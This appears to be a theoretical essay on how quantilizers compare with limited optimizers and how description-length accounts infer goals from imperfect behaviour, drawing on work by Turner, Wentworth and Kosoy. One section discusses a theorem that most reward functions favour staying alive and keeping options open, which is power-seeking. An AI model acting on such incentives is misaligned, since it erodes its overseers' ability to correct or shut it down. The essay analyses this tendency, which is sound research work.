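Suppose the optimizer picks the best strategy that a program of n bits can specify, and γ generates strategies by running random programs. Each strategy with an n-bit program then has a probability of at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ under γ, for some constant c. The optimizer's choice is one of these, so the strategies at least as good as it make up at least that share of γ. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ draws only from the top q share of γ, so every strategy it can draw is at least as good as the optimizer's choice.

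In the other direction, we can write a short program that uses a pseudo-random number generator to produce a long numbered list of strategies, as if drawn from γ. About one in 2ⁿ of them is in the top 2⁻ⁿ, so the first such strategy almost certainly appears within the first 8 × 2ⁿ entries, and we can give its number in at most n + 3 bits. The program's length is fixed, so we can describe a strategy from the top set in n bits plus a constant. An optimizer with that many bits will choose this strategy or a better one. With k more bits, it can reach the top 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᵏ⁾ and so do at least as well as all but a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the quantilizer's draws.

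The first half of the argument depends on how γ encodes strategies. It works if γ favours strategies with short programs, or if the environment has the same effect, for example because a robot can walk to a computer and type in a short program that carries out the rest of the strategy. It fails if γ is uniform over routes. On the street with 2,000 houses, a 500-bit program can specify the numerical order, so an optimizer limited to 500 bits finds the fastest route. But routes of 3,000 minutes or less make up less than 2⁻¹⁴²⁵³ of all orders, so a quantilizer with q = 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ would have less than one chance in 2¹³⁷⁵³ of drawing one of them.

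The equivalence weakens the safety case for quantilizers, because restricting an AI's output is an old idea that many researchers consider insufficient. How much it weakens the case again depends on γ. If γ consists of human actions, a 0.25-quantilizer roughly imitates a human, except that an optimizer controls two bits of the randomness, which leaves little room for a dangerous plan.

The equivalence is only about how well the strategies perform. The limited optimizer's choice has a short description by definition, unlike a quantilizer's typical draw from a large top set. We therefore cannot tell from a good score whether a system searched perfectly among simple strategies or imperfectly among all of them, though we might be able to tell from the pattern of its flaws.

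### A conclusion that does not need the exact optimum

If we replace the exact-optimum model, we have to check which conclusions relied on it. Work by Turner and others had shown that, in certain environments, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open. A similar conclusion still holds without exact optimization: *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves it for several imperfect ways of choosing, including quantilizers.

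They introduce the idea with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man that has three outcomes. Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can reach either a cherry or an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. A maximizer chooses death in the two where death has the highest utility and a fruit in the other four.

Suppose a quantilizer has a uniform base distribution and some assignment of utilities makes death more likely than the two fruits together. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry also swaps their probabilities, so the cherry becomes more likely than death. Swapping death with the apple has the same effect for the apple. Each assignment that favours death therefore gives two that favour the fruits. With q = 1/2, for example, the quantilizer takes the best outcome two-thirds of the time and the second best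 one-third. It favours death in two of the six cases and the fruits in four, the same as the maximizer. With q = 2/3, it takes each of the best two outcomes half the time, so it favours the fruits in two cases and neither death nor the fruits in the other four.

The general theorem replaces the two fruits with any set of options that contains, in a precise sense, n copies of a smaller set. For any utility function, at least n times as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. The same holds for agents that minimize utility and for any other rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, so the direction of the conclusion does not depend on perfect optimization.

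The result depends on the base distribution. Turner and Tadepalli prove it for quantilizers only when γ is uniform, and conjecture that it also holds whenever every option in the larger set is at least as likely under γ as every option in the smaller one. Without such a condition, it can fail. If γ gives death a probability of 80 percent and each fruit 10 percent, a quantilizer with q = 1/2 is more likely to choose death than a fruit in all six cases. Even when death has the lowest utility, the two fruits fill only 20 of the 50 percentage points above the cut, and death fills the other 30.

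The theorem also counts utility functions without showing which of them a real system is likely to have. We can therefore use it without knowing a system's objective, but it does not help us identify that objective.

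## How many bits does the top-fraction model cost, and when is it shortest?

The compression account compares objectives by the length of the descriptions they lead to. Under an exact-optimum model, K(x) ≤ K(f) + O(1), so a system with many accidental flaws needs an objective long enough to contain them. A top-fraction model takes the flaws out of the objective, but the description still needs bits to specify them, because it takes more bits to pick one state out of a large top set than out of a small one.

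### The code length

If a distribution P gives a state x the probability P(x), the state takes log₂(1/P(x)) bits to encode. Anyone who wants to decode the description also has to know P. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the general bound

K(x) ≤ K(P) + log₂(1/P(x)) + O(1).

A top-fraction model gives each state above the cut the probability γ(x)/q. Describing the state then takes log₂(q/γ(x)) bits, which is log₂(1/γ(x)) − log₂(1/q). To reconstruct the distribution, we also need the objective and q. If ℓ(q) is the number of bits it takes to state q, the whole description has length

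L(x) = K(f) + ℓ(q) + log₂(1/γ(x)) − log₂(1/q).

We need γ too, but we would need it even for a description without an objective, so it makes no difference to the comparison.

The travelling salesman problem, for example, asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are 19!/2 ≈ 6.08 × 10¹⁶ tours, since neither the starting point nor the direction matters. If γ is uniform over these tours, specifying which one a sales representative drove takes 55.8 bits.

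We assume that stating the objective "shortest tour, given the map" takes 10 bits and stating q takes 6. Ten bits can pick out one of 1,024 objectives. Six bits can pick out one of 64 values, and q needs only 56, from 2⁻⁰, 2⁻¹ and 2⁻² down to 2⁻⁵⁵. Rounding q up to the next power of two wastes half a bit on average. Using powers of four instead would save one bit in stating q but waste another half bit on average, so the total would fall by only half a bit.

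Now suppose the representative's tour is among the shortest 2⁻³⁰ of all tours. That fraction contains about 57 million tours, so picking out one takes 25.8 bits. The full description takes 10 + 6 + 25.8 = 41.8 bits, 14 fewer than without an objective.

The bit count "given the map" leaves out the map itself, which would take 1,900 bits if each of the 190 distances between 20 cities took ten. The figure of ten bits for the objective also depends on a description language made for the purpose, because K(x) is too coarse for a single short tour.

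However, we have to choose the language and list the 1,024 objectives before the representative sets out. Grünwald points out that after seeing the data, one can always design a code that gives them the codeword "1".

We also don't have to state q. A top-fraction model with an unspecified q is a family of distributions, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* explains that a family does not determine a code until we combine its members into a single distribution. If we average the distributions for all 56 values of q, the tour takes 40.6 bits instead of 41.8. The average also gives every tour a nonzero probability. But we then lose the statement that this tour belongs to a particular top set, which is what we want from a model.

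### When an objective pays for itself

Without an objective, the state takes log₂(1/γ(x)) bits. This term also appears in L(x), so it cancels, and the top-fraction model is shorter only if

log₂(1/q) > K(f) + ℓ(q).

The top-fraction model gives a shorter description only when the bits of optimization exceed the bits needed to state the objective and q. In the example, the break-even point is 16 bits, or the top 2⁻¹⁶ (one tour in 65,536). A tour in the top 2⁻¹⁰ is better than 99.9 percent of all tours, but describing it with the objective takes 61.8 bits, six more than describing it without the objective. On the compression account, we shouldn't conclude from this one tour that the representative was trying to keep the distance short.

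This is strict because there are 1,024 objectives on the list. If their rankings are unrelated, we should expect a random tour to be in the top 1/1,024 for one of them, so it would have 10 bits of optimization for that objective by chance. But a saving of 14 bits happens by chance at most about once in 16,384 times.

Weak optimization can justify only simple objectives. If a tour has 10 bits of optimization for some objective and q takes 6 bits, the objective has to fit in fewer than 4 bits for the model to shorten the description. A tour in the top quarter has only 2 bits of optimization, which is less than q alone takes. An objective that also rewards visiting three particular cities in a particular order takes about 12.7 bits more, since there are 20 × 19 × 18 ways to choose them, and this moves the break-even point from the top 2⁻¹⁶ to about the top 2⁻²⁹. On a single 20-city tour, no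 objective longer than 55.8 bits can save as many bits as it takes to describe, even if the tour is perfect.

Repeated observations relax this limit. Suppose the representative visits 20 different cities every week, and the tour is always in the top sixteenth. Each tour then saves 4 bits, and we have to state the objective and q only once. After four weeks the savings equal the bits needed to state them, and from the fifth week on the description is shorter with the objective than without it. How complicated an objective we can support therefore depends on the total optimization across all our observations, which can be large even if each one shows only weak optimization.

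### The single best tour and the rank of a tour

If the top set has only one member, q equals γ(x) and the last two terms of L(x) cancel, leaving K(f) + ℓ(q). The exact-optimum model is therefore the special case in which the top set contains only the best state. In the example, we can let one of the unused six-bit values stand for "only the best tour". The shortest tour then takes 16 bits, compared with 10 under a model that allows only the best tour and leaves out q. The six extra bits encode q, which is needed to allow for imperfect tours.

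A representative who picks at random from the best 57 million tours will occasionally pick the shortest by luck. We would then describe the tour as an exact optimum, although a random draw produced it. Vereshchagin and Vitányi discuss a similar case in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*. Suppose 100,000 tosses of a fair coin all come up 0. A method that infers a fair coin from this sequence is bad, even though it happens to be right. They conclude that the task is to model the data as well as possible, since we can rarely be sure that the true source is among the candidates.

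Instead of stating q, we could state the tour's rank, such as "the 50,000,000th shortest tour". This number has 26 binary digits, but the decoder also has to know where it ends. Grünwald gives a simple code for whole numbers that needs no upper limit and takes 2 log₂ r + 1 bits for the number r. For the last tour in the top 2⁻³⁰, that is 52.5 bits, and adding the objective brings the description to 62.5 bits, which is longer than the description without an objective. A shorter code states the number of digits first, in 6 bits, and then the digits themselves. With the objective, the total is then about 42 bits, almost exactly the same as for the top-fraction model.

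This happens because the number of digits gives the rough size of the top set, and if we list the set from best to worst, the tour's position in the list is its rank. We have only moved the line between model and remainder. *Algorithmic Statistics* describes how freely this line can move. We can cut any model set into 2ᵈ parts in some standard way and take the part that contains x as the new model. The model becomes about d bits longer and the position within it d bits shorter. We therefore can't infer from the total length that 16 bits of the description are pattern and 25.8 bits are accident. We get that split by choosing the shortest model among descriptions of equal total length.

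### The best tour plus a list of corrections

We could also describe the representative's tour as the shortest tour with a few corrections. A natural correction is the *two-edge exchange*, which removes two legs of the tour, reverses one of the two resulting pieces, and rejoins them. Stattenberger, Dankesreiter and colleagues, in *On the exact number of possibilities for cutting and reconnecting the tour*, count exactly N(N − 3)/2 such exchanges for N cities, because removing two neighbouring legs never gives a new tour. For 20 cities there are 170, so naming one takes log₂(170) ≈ 7.4 bits. If we use 3 bits for the number of corrections, a tour with k corrections takes 10 + 3 + 7.4k bits.

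| The tour's share | Top-fraction model | Corrected optimum is shorter for |
|---|---|---|
| Top 2⁻⁵⁰ | 21.8 bits | up to 1 correction (20.4 bits) |
| Top 2⁻⁴⁰ | 31.8 bits | up to 2 corrections (27.8 bits) |
| Top 2⁻³⁰ | 41.8 bits | up to 3 corrections (35.2 bits) |
| Top 2⁻²⁰ | 51.8 bits | up to 5 corrections (50.0 bits) |

For a tour in the top 2⁻³⁰, the list of corrections is the shortest description if it has at most three corrections. This limit is approximate. If the order of the corrections doesn't matter, a list that leaves it out saves 4.6 bits on four corrections, which is enough to make it the shortest there too. With six corrections, the simple list takes 57.5 bits, and a description that ignores the objective would be shorter.

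The list of corrections gets longer with the number of flaws, regardless of how much each one matters. The number of bits the top-fraction model needs depends on the tour's rank, which is determined by how much distance the flaws add rather than how many there are. One bad exchange can send the representative across the country and back. If this puts an otherwise perfect tour in only the top 2⁻²⁰ of tours, the top-fraction model needs 51.8 bits to describe it, while the list of corrections needs only 20.4.

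The opposite happens when a tour is good but quite unlike the best one. Each exchange brings in two new legs, so a tour that shares no leg with the shortest needs at least ten exchanges, which take at least 87 bits to describe, even if the tour is only a mile longer. In the top-fraction model, such a tour takes the same number of bits as any other with the same q.

*EB-GLS* (2017), a paper on a search method for the problem, reviews earlier studies that found a strong correlation between a tour's length and the number of legs in which it differs from the best tour. Researchers call this pattern a big valley. It favours the list of corrections, since a better tour generally needs fewer of them. But *Local Optima Networks* (2014) reports that the valley breaks up into several funnels very close to the optimum, so some excellent tours are far from the best one. Even optimal tours can be far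 apart when there are several. *EB-GLS* mentions one problem whose two optimal tours differ in only 2 legs, and another set of optimal tours in which any two differ in at least 777. Getting from one of those tours to another would take hundreds of exchanges.

In the 20-city example, at least 91 percent of the tours in the top 2⁻³⁰ are four or more exchanges away from the shortest tour. Three exchanges or fewer can produce at most 1 + 170 + 170² + 170³ ≈ 4.9 million different tours, and the top 2⁻³⁰ contains about 57 million. For a tour that a quantilizer drew, the simple list of exchanges is therefore usually the longer description. If we find a tour that is two exchanges away from the shortest, it more likely came from a representative who had the best tour and made two mistakes than from a quantilizer.

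The corrected optimum thus tends to give a shorter description when an otherwise perfect system has isolated slips, while the top-fraction model tends to give a shorter one when the flaws are numerous, entangled with each other and individually minor. We don't have to decide in advance which kind of flaws we are dealing with, because one extra bit can specify which code we are using.

### A short rule can produce a complicated system

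Michele Campolo's post *Goals and short descriptions* (2020) is one of the few texts that connect quantilizers with description length. Campolo writes a policy as a list of actions, one for every possible observation. Most such lists have no description much shorter than the list itself, but a policy that reinforcement learning produces from a simple reward has one. For example, a short program can give the exit of a maze a reward of 1 and every other square the same small negative reward. This program gives us the policy once we have the map, and it works for larger mazes too. Campolo takes such low complexity as a sign that behaviour is directed at a goal.

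A policy that is best by some evaluation has a short description, namely the evaluation plus the word "best". Campolo then replaces this policy with one that a quantilizer picks from the top portion q, and calls the change in complexity negligible.

This is true of the rule, since "draw from the top 2⁻³⁰ by length" takes only six bits more than "take the shortest tour", but not of the tour that the rule produces. In Campolo's notation, the policy equals the best one under the shortest-tour rule. Under the top-fraction rule it is only a member of the top set, and the rule doesn't tell us which member.

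In a 1965 remark quoted in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023), Kolmogorov described a very large set that has a comparatively short description, but almost all of whose members have a complexity close to the logarithm of the number of members. A short rule for a set therefore doesn't make its members simple. For the representative's tour, the rule takes 16 bits and picking out the tour from the set takes another 25.8.

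The gap is much wider for larger systems. Suppose a maze has 1,000 squares and a policy chooses one of four directions on each, so listing a policy takes 2,000 bits. A quantilizer that draws from the top 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of all policies achieves 100 bits of optimization, but nearly every policy it draws still has a complexity of around 1,900 bits. Judged by total complexity, such a policy looks almost as aimless as a random list. The evidence of a goal is that mentioning it shortens the policy's description by 100 bits, which we can see only by comparing the policy with what γ would have produced.

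Campolo also considers a policy that behaves optimally most of the time and otherwise takes a default action, such as waiting for instructions. This is a small change to the optimal policy. If the policy waits on 10 of the 1,000 squares, it takes about 78 bits to say which ones. The result is an optimum with a few corrections, and there are far fewer policies of that kind than policies in the top 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

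The source of the randomness also matters. If a quantilizer uses a short pseudo-random program with a short seed, we can rerun it and get the same tour, so the tour has a short description. A commenter on the post imagines 50,000 bytes of code that train a chess-playing network with a billion bytes of parameters. The commenter expects Campolo to put the network's complexity at 50,000 bytes, since running time doesn't count. That is correct if the code always produces the same network. If training also uses random numbers from outside, they can account for much of the network, and its description has to include whatever part of them it depends on.

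### Is the tour typical of its top set?

Everything so far treats the tour as an arbitrary member of its top set. Kolmogorov's *structure function* offers a way to check this. Vereshchagin and Vitányi define it as

h(α) = min { log₂|S| : S contains x, and K(S) ≤ α }.

For each α, we take the smallest set that contains x and that we can describe in at most α bits. The function gives the logarithm of that set's size, which is the number of bits we still need to pick x out of the set.

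For the representative's tour, h starts at 55.8 bits, because with no budget the only model is the set of all tours. With a few bits, we can cut this set into equal parts and say which part contains the tour. Each bit halves the set, so h falls by 1 for every bit we spend. With 15 bits, we are down to 40.8. With 16 bits, we can describe the top 2⁻³⁰ by length, and h drops to 25.8. Another halving would have brought it only to 39.8, so the drop goes 14 bits further, which is exactly the saving from the objective. If the tour has no other pattern, h then falls by 1 per bit again and reaches zero at 41.8. (These figures ignore small overheads.)

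A summary of Kolmogorov's 1974 talk describes a curve like this one and calls an object with no short description random only in a negative sense. The object is random in a positive sense if h drops early, at a set with a short description, and then falls by one bit for each bit added to the description. Vereshchagin and Vitányi interpret the simplest set on this final slope as containing all the meaningful information in x, so the extra bits in longer descriptions only describe noise.

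The check is whether x looks *typical* in the set. Let K(x | S) be the number of bits it takes to describe x once we have S. For most members, this is about log₂|S|. The *randomness deficiency* is the shortfall,

δ(x | S) = log₂|S| − K(x | S).

Only about one member in 2ᵈ has a deficiency of more than d bits. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that a member with a small enough deficiency has every simple property that nearly all members share. If x has a large deficiency, it has a distinguishing feature that the model does not capture.

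The model may be missing a second objective. Suppose the representative's tour is in the top 2⁻³⁰ by length and, among those 57 million tours, in the top 2⁻²⁰ for low tolls. If stating the second objective again takes 10 bits and stating its fraction takes 6, the description shrinks by 4 bits, from 41.8 to 37.8. The break-even condition is the same as before, except that the first top set is now the base distribution.

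A shorter description can also come from a regularity in the flaws. The absent-minded driver, who reversed about half of the pairs on a street with 2,000 houses, took a route that we can describe in about 1,000 bits. Picking it out of its top set takes more than 1,300 bits, so the route is very untypical of that set. In most routes of this length, the reversals don't line up with the pairs 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on. The pairs are part of how the driver works, so we would be wrong to add them to the objective.

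The search that produced a system can also give it a property that shortens its description. One common method, called 2-opt, starts with any tour and makes two-edge exchanges that shorten it until no such exchange is left. In *Counting Locally Optimal Tours in the TSP*, Manthey and van Rhijn (2024) proved an upper bound on the number of tours with this property when the distances are independent random numbers. From numerical experiments, they conjecture a sharper bound, roughly the square root of the number of all tours. For 20 cities the square root is about 2²⁸, but this is a rough estimate because the conjecture is about how the number grows and real distances are not independent. If the estimate is right, specifying that no exchange shortens the tour saves about 28 bits, nearly as much as specifying that it is in the top 2⁻³⁰. If most other tours in the top set could still be shortened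 by an exchange, a tour that can't be is untypical, and listing only the locally optimal members would give it a shorter code.

We can test typicality informally by drawing random examples from the model and comparing them with the original. Vereshchagin and Vitányi give the example of sending a picture of rain over a channel with little capacity. The sender can say just that the picture shows rain and let the receiver draw the drops at random, because the new picture serves just as well as the original. To test a tour this way, we can have a computer try random tours until it finds a hundred in the top 2⁻³⁰, which takes about a billion attempts per tour. If we can easily tell the representative's tour from these, the model is incomplete.

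We can't replace this test with a general calculation, because no program computes K(x | S) for every x and S. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that even the smallest deficiency achievable within a given budget cannot be usefully approximated. But they also prove that the set giving the shortest two-part code within a budget makes x about as typical as any set within that budget can, so we can search for shorter and shorter two-part codes instead. The margin of error grows only with the logarithm of the length of x, but it still matters for a tour of 56 bits.

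A good model needs a short code as well as typical data. Semenov and colleagues give the example of a set containing just two unrelated random strings. Each string is perfectly typical of the set, but describing the set means describing both. For two random tours of 20 cities, that would take about 112 bits, twice as many as describing one tour directly.

We can trust a comparison of code lengths only if the data are typical. Vitányi and Li's *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* shows that choosing the shortest description is valid, broadly speaking, when the data are random relative to every hypothesis under consideration. For an atypical tour, L(x) overstates how many bits the tour needs given the objective. We might then reject an objective because of a pattern in the tour that is unrelated to that objective.

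### Which sets can serve as models?

The structure function allows any set with a short description as a model, and Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, argues that this makes it nearly useless for telling good models from bad. Suppose a computer runs all programs of up to k bits and lists their outputs in the order they appear. We can cut this list into blocks and use the block containing a string x as the model for x. Epstein shows that, for almost every string, some such block has a very short description and gives a two-part code about as short as possible. The string is typical of the block, but all we can learn about the string from the block is roughly how complex it is.

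The exceptions are strings that contain a lot of information about which programs halt. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that structure functions can take essentially every possible shape, which suggests that they distinguish many kinds of data. Epstein replies that strings whose structure functions have unusual shapes are mathematical constructions. The reply relies on a postulate of Leonid Levin's, which implies that we will never find such strings in the physical world. If Epstein is right, the structure function has the same uninformative shape for every tour anyone has driven.

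Epstein's remedy is to severely limit which models we allow and how we encode them. The early drop in the representative's curve appears only under such a limit, one that allows top sets and ordinary subdivisions but excludes blocks taken from a list of program outputs.

The top-fraction model has such limits because it allows only sets that contain the top fraction γ by some objective. In the 20-city example, the objective has to come from a list of 1,024. The model saves at least one bit on a tour only if the tour is in the top 2⁻¹⁷ for at least one objective on the list, which is true of at most one random tour in 128.

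## How do existing compression accounts of goals handle incomplete optimization?

A top-fraction model shortens the description of a state by log₂(1/q) bits, but it needs extra bits to state the objective and q. Several other accounts of goals involve a similar trade-off between how simple a goal is and how well a system achieves it. They all allow for imperfect systems, but in different ways, so whether a system counts as having a goal sometimes depends on which account is used.

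### Turning a utility function into a code

We can shorten messages on average by giving short codewords to common things, as Morse code does by using a single dot for the letter e. A state with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so we ordinarily choose the probabilities to fit the world. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), John Wentworth instead keeps the code fixed and has an optimizer change the world until its description in that code is short.

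Wentworth uses Flint's example of building a house. Suppose a model M₂ assigns high probability to a house being on a site. In the code based on M₂, a finished house has a short codeword and a pile of lumber has a long one. Builders who turn the lumber into a house therefore shorten the description of the site.

More formally, let X be the state of the world, and let M₁(θ) be the model that gives the actual distribution of X when the optimizer's choices are θ. To optimize is to change θ so that the expected code length,

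E[−log₂ P(X | M₂) | M₁(θ)],

becomes smaller. If there are finitely many states, we can turn any utility function u into a suitable M₂ by setting

P(x | M₂) = 2^(αu(x)) / Z.

Here α is any positive number, and Z is the sum of 2^(αu(x)) over all states, so the probabilities add up to 1. (Wentworth uses powers of e, which changes only the unit.) The codeword for x has log₂ Z − αu(x) bits. Since the optimizer cannot affect Z or α, lowering the expected code length is the same as raising the expected utility.

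Suppose the site has 1,000 possible states with piles of lumber, 100 with a half-built house and 10 with a finished one, and their utilities are 0, 5 and 10. With α = 1, Z is 14,440, and their codewords are 13.8, 8.8 and 3.8 bits long. If the builders always finish the house, the expected length is 3.8 bits. If they finish four times out of five and otherwise leave it half-built, the expected length is 4.8 bits. Incomplete optimization reduces the expected length by less than complete optimization does, and no state has an infinitely long codeword.

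M₂ does not predict what a successful optimizer will do. A commenter on Wentworth's post points out that an optimizer that could bring about any distribution would put all the probability on the state with the highest utility. Builders who reproduced M₂ exactly would finish the house only 71 percent of the time, and the expected length would be 5.6 bits. Wentworth splits the expected length into the entropy of X, which measures how unpredictable the state is, and a second term for how far X's distribution is from M₂. Optimizing means making the world look like M₂ only if the entropy cannot change. Other commenters noticed that the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference also represents an agent's preferences as a probability distribution.

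The lengths depend on α. With α = 2, the builders have the same preferences, but finishing a half-built house saves 10 bits instead of 5. Yudkowsky's count has no parameter like α. A half-built house is in the top 110 of 1,110 states, so it has 3.3 bits of optimization, while a finished one has 6.8. But this count doesn't measure how much better the finished house is.

### Unlimited utilities and easy goals

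Daniel Kokotajlo objected that many utility functions have no upper limit. Someone who wants as many paperclips as possible always prefers a world with one more, but a codeword cannot have fewer than zero bits, so some world must have the shortest codeword. Rohin Shah replied that a world with room for more paperclips is also bigger and takes more bits to describe before optimization, so optimization can save more bits.

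Wentworth replied by capping the number of paperclips and then raising the cap. With a cap of n, a world with x paperclips has a codeword of log₂ Zₙ − αx bits. As n grows, log₂ Zₙ goes to infinity, but each extra paperclip still makes the codeword α bits shorter, so we can still tell which of two worlds is better. But a compression account also has to compare total lengths under different utility functions, which we can't do if they are all infinite. The problem doesn't arise for delivery routes or tours, because there are finitely many of them.

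The commenter localdeity raised the opposite worry. Suppose the world has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and somebody hates a random quarter of them and likes the rest. Satisfying this person shortens the description of the world only from 100 bits to 99.58, however strongly the person feels. Wentworth considers this an advantage, since such a large target is easy to hit and leaves plenty of room for what other people want. In the top-fraction model, q is 3/4, which is 0.42 bits of optimization. Specifying which quarter the person hates would take about 10³⁰ bits, so on a compression account we could never infer this preference from the state of the world.

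The bits also don't measure effort. In another of localdeity's examples, there are ten heavy rocks and a wall with ten rows of ten cubbyholes. Filling the top row narrows down the possibilities as much as filling the bottom row, but takes more work. Wentworth answered that the energy could have served other purposes, so we should include the rest of the world in the state. That may be right in principle, but it makes the measure much harder to apply to a single system.

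Wentworth derives a code from a given utility function. In a compression account, we start with a system and search for its utility function, so we need a penalty for complicated ones, which Wentworth's account does not have. Without one, we could choose a u that is 1 for the route a van actually took and 0 for every other route, then make that route's codeword as short as we like by increasing α. To find goals with these codes, we would have to add K(u) bits to the code length for describing the utility function.

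With that addition, the top-fraction model for a uniform γ is a limiting case. Let u be 1 for states in the top fraction q and 0 for others. If α is very large, M₂ spreads almost all its probability evenly over the top set, and each member has a codeword of about log₂(q/γ(x)) bits. Every member of the top set is perfect by this utility function.

### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, asks whether behaviour alone can show that an agent has goals and what they are. She represents the agent's behaviour as a policy π, which specifies an action after every possible history. She represents its goal as a utility function U and its beliefs about the environment as a prior ζ.

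Requiring π to be optimal for some U and ζ excludes no policy, because U can reward the agent just for following π, as in Shah's recipe, or the prior ζ can contain the belief that any departure from π leads to disaster. Complexity is defined only up to a constant, so limiting the complexity of U and ζ would give a clear distinction only if the policy were much more complex than the goal and the prior together. An optimal policy can't be much more complex than they are, because "the optimal policy for U and ζ" describes it in K(U) + K(ζ) + O(1) bits, which is the inequality K(x) ≤ K(f) + O(1) again.

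Kosoy therefore gives up optimality as the criterion and looks at how complex a policy has to be to do as well as π. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if, for some U and ζ, every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g.

Here ζ₀ is the Solomonoff prior, which favours environments that a short program can produce, and D(ζ₀‖ζ) measures, in bits, how far ζ departs from it.

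This definition doesn't require describing the policy's flaws. If π gets worse, more policies can match it, and some of them will probably be simpler, which lowers g. Kosoy calls a policy perfectly goal-directed if g is infinite, meaning that no program can do as well.

For a given U and ζ, g is essentially Yudkowsky's measure with a base distribution that gives each policy a weight of 2 to the power of minus its complexity. To see why, let m be the complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well as π. That policy alone has a weight of about 2⁻ᵐ, so q is at least about that large. Conversely, the argument that compares quantilizers with optimizers of limited output shows that a top set with share q contains a policy of about log₂(1/q) bits. So m is roughly log₂(1/q), and

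g ≈ log₂(1/q) − K(U) − D(ζ₀‖ζ).

The top-fraction model saves log₂(1/q) − K(f) − ℓ(q) bits. Both this formula and Kosoy's subtract the description length of the goal from the bits of optimization. Kosoy's also subtracts the description length of the agent's beliefs, but has no term for the bits needed to state q.

The result depends heavily on the base distribution. The absent-minded driver on the street with 2,000 houses has more than 14,000 bits of optimization if all orders are equally likely. But visiting the houses in numerical order is even faster, and a very short program can print the numbers from 1 to 2,000. When routes are weighted by simplicity, those at least as good as the driver's are common, so g for travel time is close to zero. This fits Kosoy's aim that a policy should have to do "hard work" to reach a goal before we explain the policy by that goal. It also means that an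 optimized system can have a low g.

Hard problems raise a similar difficulty if computing time isn't counted. Given the map, a short program can try all the tours of 20 cities and print the shortest. So a sales representative's tour, however good, has at most K(f) + O(1) bits of optimization under the simplicity-weighted distribution, and g can never exceed a constant.

Kosoy's first solution was to count computation as part of complexity, using a weighted sum that includes program length, memory use and the logarithm of running time. Because of the logarithm, searching through all n-bit strings adds about as much complexity as writing out n bits. Trying every 20-city tour would then add about 56 bits, as many as listing the tour. Kosoy later realized that the definition also works without counting computation, because the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable. If an agent's prior is close to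 it, D(ζ₀‖ζ) is small, but there may be no short program that finds the best policy. That doesn't help with a tour on a known map, where a program can work out everything relevant.

A commenter doubted that the definition excludes contrived goals like those from Shah's recipe. Such a reward function is the policy with a small wrapper around it, so every deterministic policy seems to maximize some reward function only a few bits more complex than the policy itself. Kosoy replied that a few extra bits are far too many. K(U) is then about as large as K(π), and since π does at least as well as itself, the definition requires K(π) ≥ K(U) + g, so g cannot be substantial. The commenter then argued that any way of shortening the reward function would also shorten the policy, so the policy could never be much more complex than the reward function. That is true of the contrived reward function but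 not of all others. For a policy with a high g, the relevant reward function is a different one that is much simpler than the policy.

### PreDCA and the top-fraction code

Kosoy later used a similar measure in PreDCA ("Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance"), a proposal for an AI that works out which agents could have prevented it from existing, identifies its user among them, and infers what the user wants. Users are not perfect at getting what they want, so the inference has to tolerate their mistakes.

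The measure comes from *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Alexander Appel. Let G be a program, G* the policy it carries out, and ξ a baseline distribution over policies. The intelligence of G is minus the logarithm of the probability that a random policy from ξ has a loss no greater than G*'s. This is the number of bits of optimization relative to ξ. Kosoy and Appel suggest a ξ that favours simple policies.

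*PreDCA*, a summary of a talk by Kosoy, gives the probability that G has the utility function U as

Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G*)],

where π is again a random policy from ξ. (The summary explains the denominator as the chance that a random policy does worse, but the formula correctly counts the policies that do at least as well.) The denominator is therefore q, and minus the logarithm of the whole expression is

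K(U) − log₂(1/q) + constant.

The code length in the top-fraction model is K(f) + ℓ(q) + log₂(1/γ(x)) − log₂(1/q). The term log₂(1/γ(x)) is the same for every objective, so this expression differs from PreDCA's only by a constant and by ℓ(q). If every value of q takes the same number of bits to state, as with the six bits for the representative's tour, the two expressions rank objectives identically. The most probable utility function in PreDCA is then the objective that gives the shortest top-fraction description, even though PreDCA's formula doesn't assume that anyone drew the policy from a top set.

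Leaving out ℓ(q) matters when we ask whether there is a goal at all. *PreDCA* scores how much a program resembles an agent by subtracting K(U) from its intelligence. Scored this way with a uniform base distribution, the representative's tour gets 30 − 10 = 20 bits, whereas the top-fraction model saves only 14. The higher score is too generous because a random tour typically has about 10 bits of optimization for one of the 1,024 objectives by luck, which is enough for a score of zero.

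We can also see the problem if we try to use γ(x)/q as a probability, with q set to each tour's own share. The best tour then gets 1, the second best 1/2, the third best 1/3, and so on. Over all 6.08 × 10¹⁶ tours, these values add up to about 39. We have to divide them by 39 to make them sum to 1, which adds 5.3 bits to each tour's code length and nearly accounts for the six bits it takes to state q.

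Soto (2022), in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled*, gives the example of Alice, who takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a varied basket. "Pick these four things in this order" fits her behaviour perfectly, but "pick red things" is much simpler. Suppose the basket holds 20 items, five of them red, and all 116,280 sequences of four items are equally likely under ξ. Only 120 sequences are entirely red, so one random sequence in 969 satisfies "pick red things" as well as Alice's does. If that goal takes 5 bits to state, its weight is 969/2^5, or about 30. Only one sequence in 116,280 matches the exact list, but the list takes about 16.8 bits to state, so its weight is about 1.

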